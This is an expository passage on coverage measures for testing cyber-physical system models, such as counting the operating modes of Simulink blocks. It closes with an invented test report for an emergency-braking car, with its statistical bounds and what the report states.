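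A coarser measure counts operating modes. *Instrumentation and Coverage Analysis of Cyber Physical System Models* (Thekkalore Srinivasa, 2016) describes a program that finds where a Simulink model behaves discontinuously. A switch block, for example, has two modes because it passes on one of two signals. A saturation block keeps a signal between two limits and has three modes: at the lower limit, between the limits and at the upper limit. The program adds outputs that show which mode is active and connects the result to S-TaLiRo, which can steer simulations towards modes not yet visited. Preliminary results appeared in *Requirements driven falsification with coverage metrics* (Dokhanchi, Zutshi and colleagues, 2015). A related patent, *Automated test generation for structural coverage for temporal logic falsification*, also defines coverage on the components that cause discontinuities instead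 of on the continuous states.

Mode coverage can show that a campaign never activated part of the controller, which a robustness score may not reveal. If a backup mode was never active, the tester has no evidence about it.

High mode coverage is harder to interpret. A single visit to a mode counts as coverage, even if a failure occurs only when the mode stays active for ten seconds. Full coverage may also be impossible. The fuel-control model that Thekkalore Srinivasa tested has two switches and two saturation blocks, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations of modes. But both saturation blocks have an infinite upper limit, which the signals can never reach, so at most 16 combinations can occur.

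The measure also provides little information about a neural network. A network with smooth activation functions contains no switches, but its output can change almost as abruptly as if it did. With rectified linear units, each neuron has two modes, so 1,000 neurons have 2^1,000 combinations of modes. Khandait's PySOAR-C, a version of SOAR designed to achieve coverage as well as find violations, must be given the system's modes in advance, so it has the same limitation.

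### A model report

In this invented example, a tester checks a car with automatic emergency braking and a neural network that recognises obstacles. The inputs are the initial speed (15 to 20 metres per second), the distance to the obstacle (60 to 120 metres) and the brightness of the scene (0 to 1). The tester simulates 300 runs with inputs drawn independently and uniformly from these ranges, then 300 more with inputs chosen by a guided search. The monitor scores all 600 runs against all three parts of the specification.

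| | Distance | False braking | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The gap to the obstacle always exceeds 5 m | While the obstacle is over 80 m away, braking stays below 3 m/s² | The car stops less than 40 m from the obstacle |
| Random runs scored | 300 | 300, of which 200 started over 80 m away | 300 |
| Guided runs that pursued it | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Lowest robustness | −2.0 m | 0.4 m/s² | 3.8 m |
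| Verdict | Violated in 2 random and 9 guided runs, replay confirmed | No violation found | No violation found |
| Permitted sentence | "With input 217, the simulated car comes within 3 metres of the obstacle, so the model violates this requirement." | "At most 2.0% of the permitted inputs that start over 80 metres away violate this requirement." | "At most 1.4% of the permitted inputs violate this requirement. No search tried to break it." |

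The two percentages hold jointly with 95% confidence. Both include the correction for three parts, because the distance requirement failed in the random runs. For false braking, the tester uses N = 200 and limits the claim to inputs on which the condition applied, because the other 100 runs passed vacuously.

Calculating a bound from all 600 runs would be a mistake, because half of them came from the guided search. The tester also can't claim that the car does not brake without cause, since 2% of the inputs could still make it do so.

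The report should also state what the simulation leaves out. In this example, the road is dry, the obstacle is always a stationary car, and the simulator draws the camera images, which may differ from real ones. The report should give the integration step and the sampling step too, so that a reader can judge whether a margin of 0.4 is larger than the numerical error.

The report should identify the exact version of the network, for example by a checksum of its weights. If engineers retrain the network, neither percentage applies to the new version until the tester has simulated a fresh set of random inputs with it.
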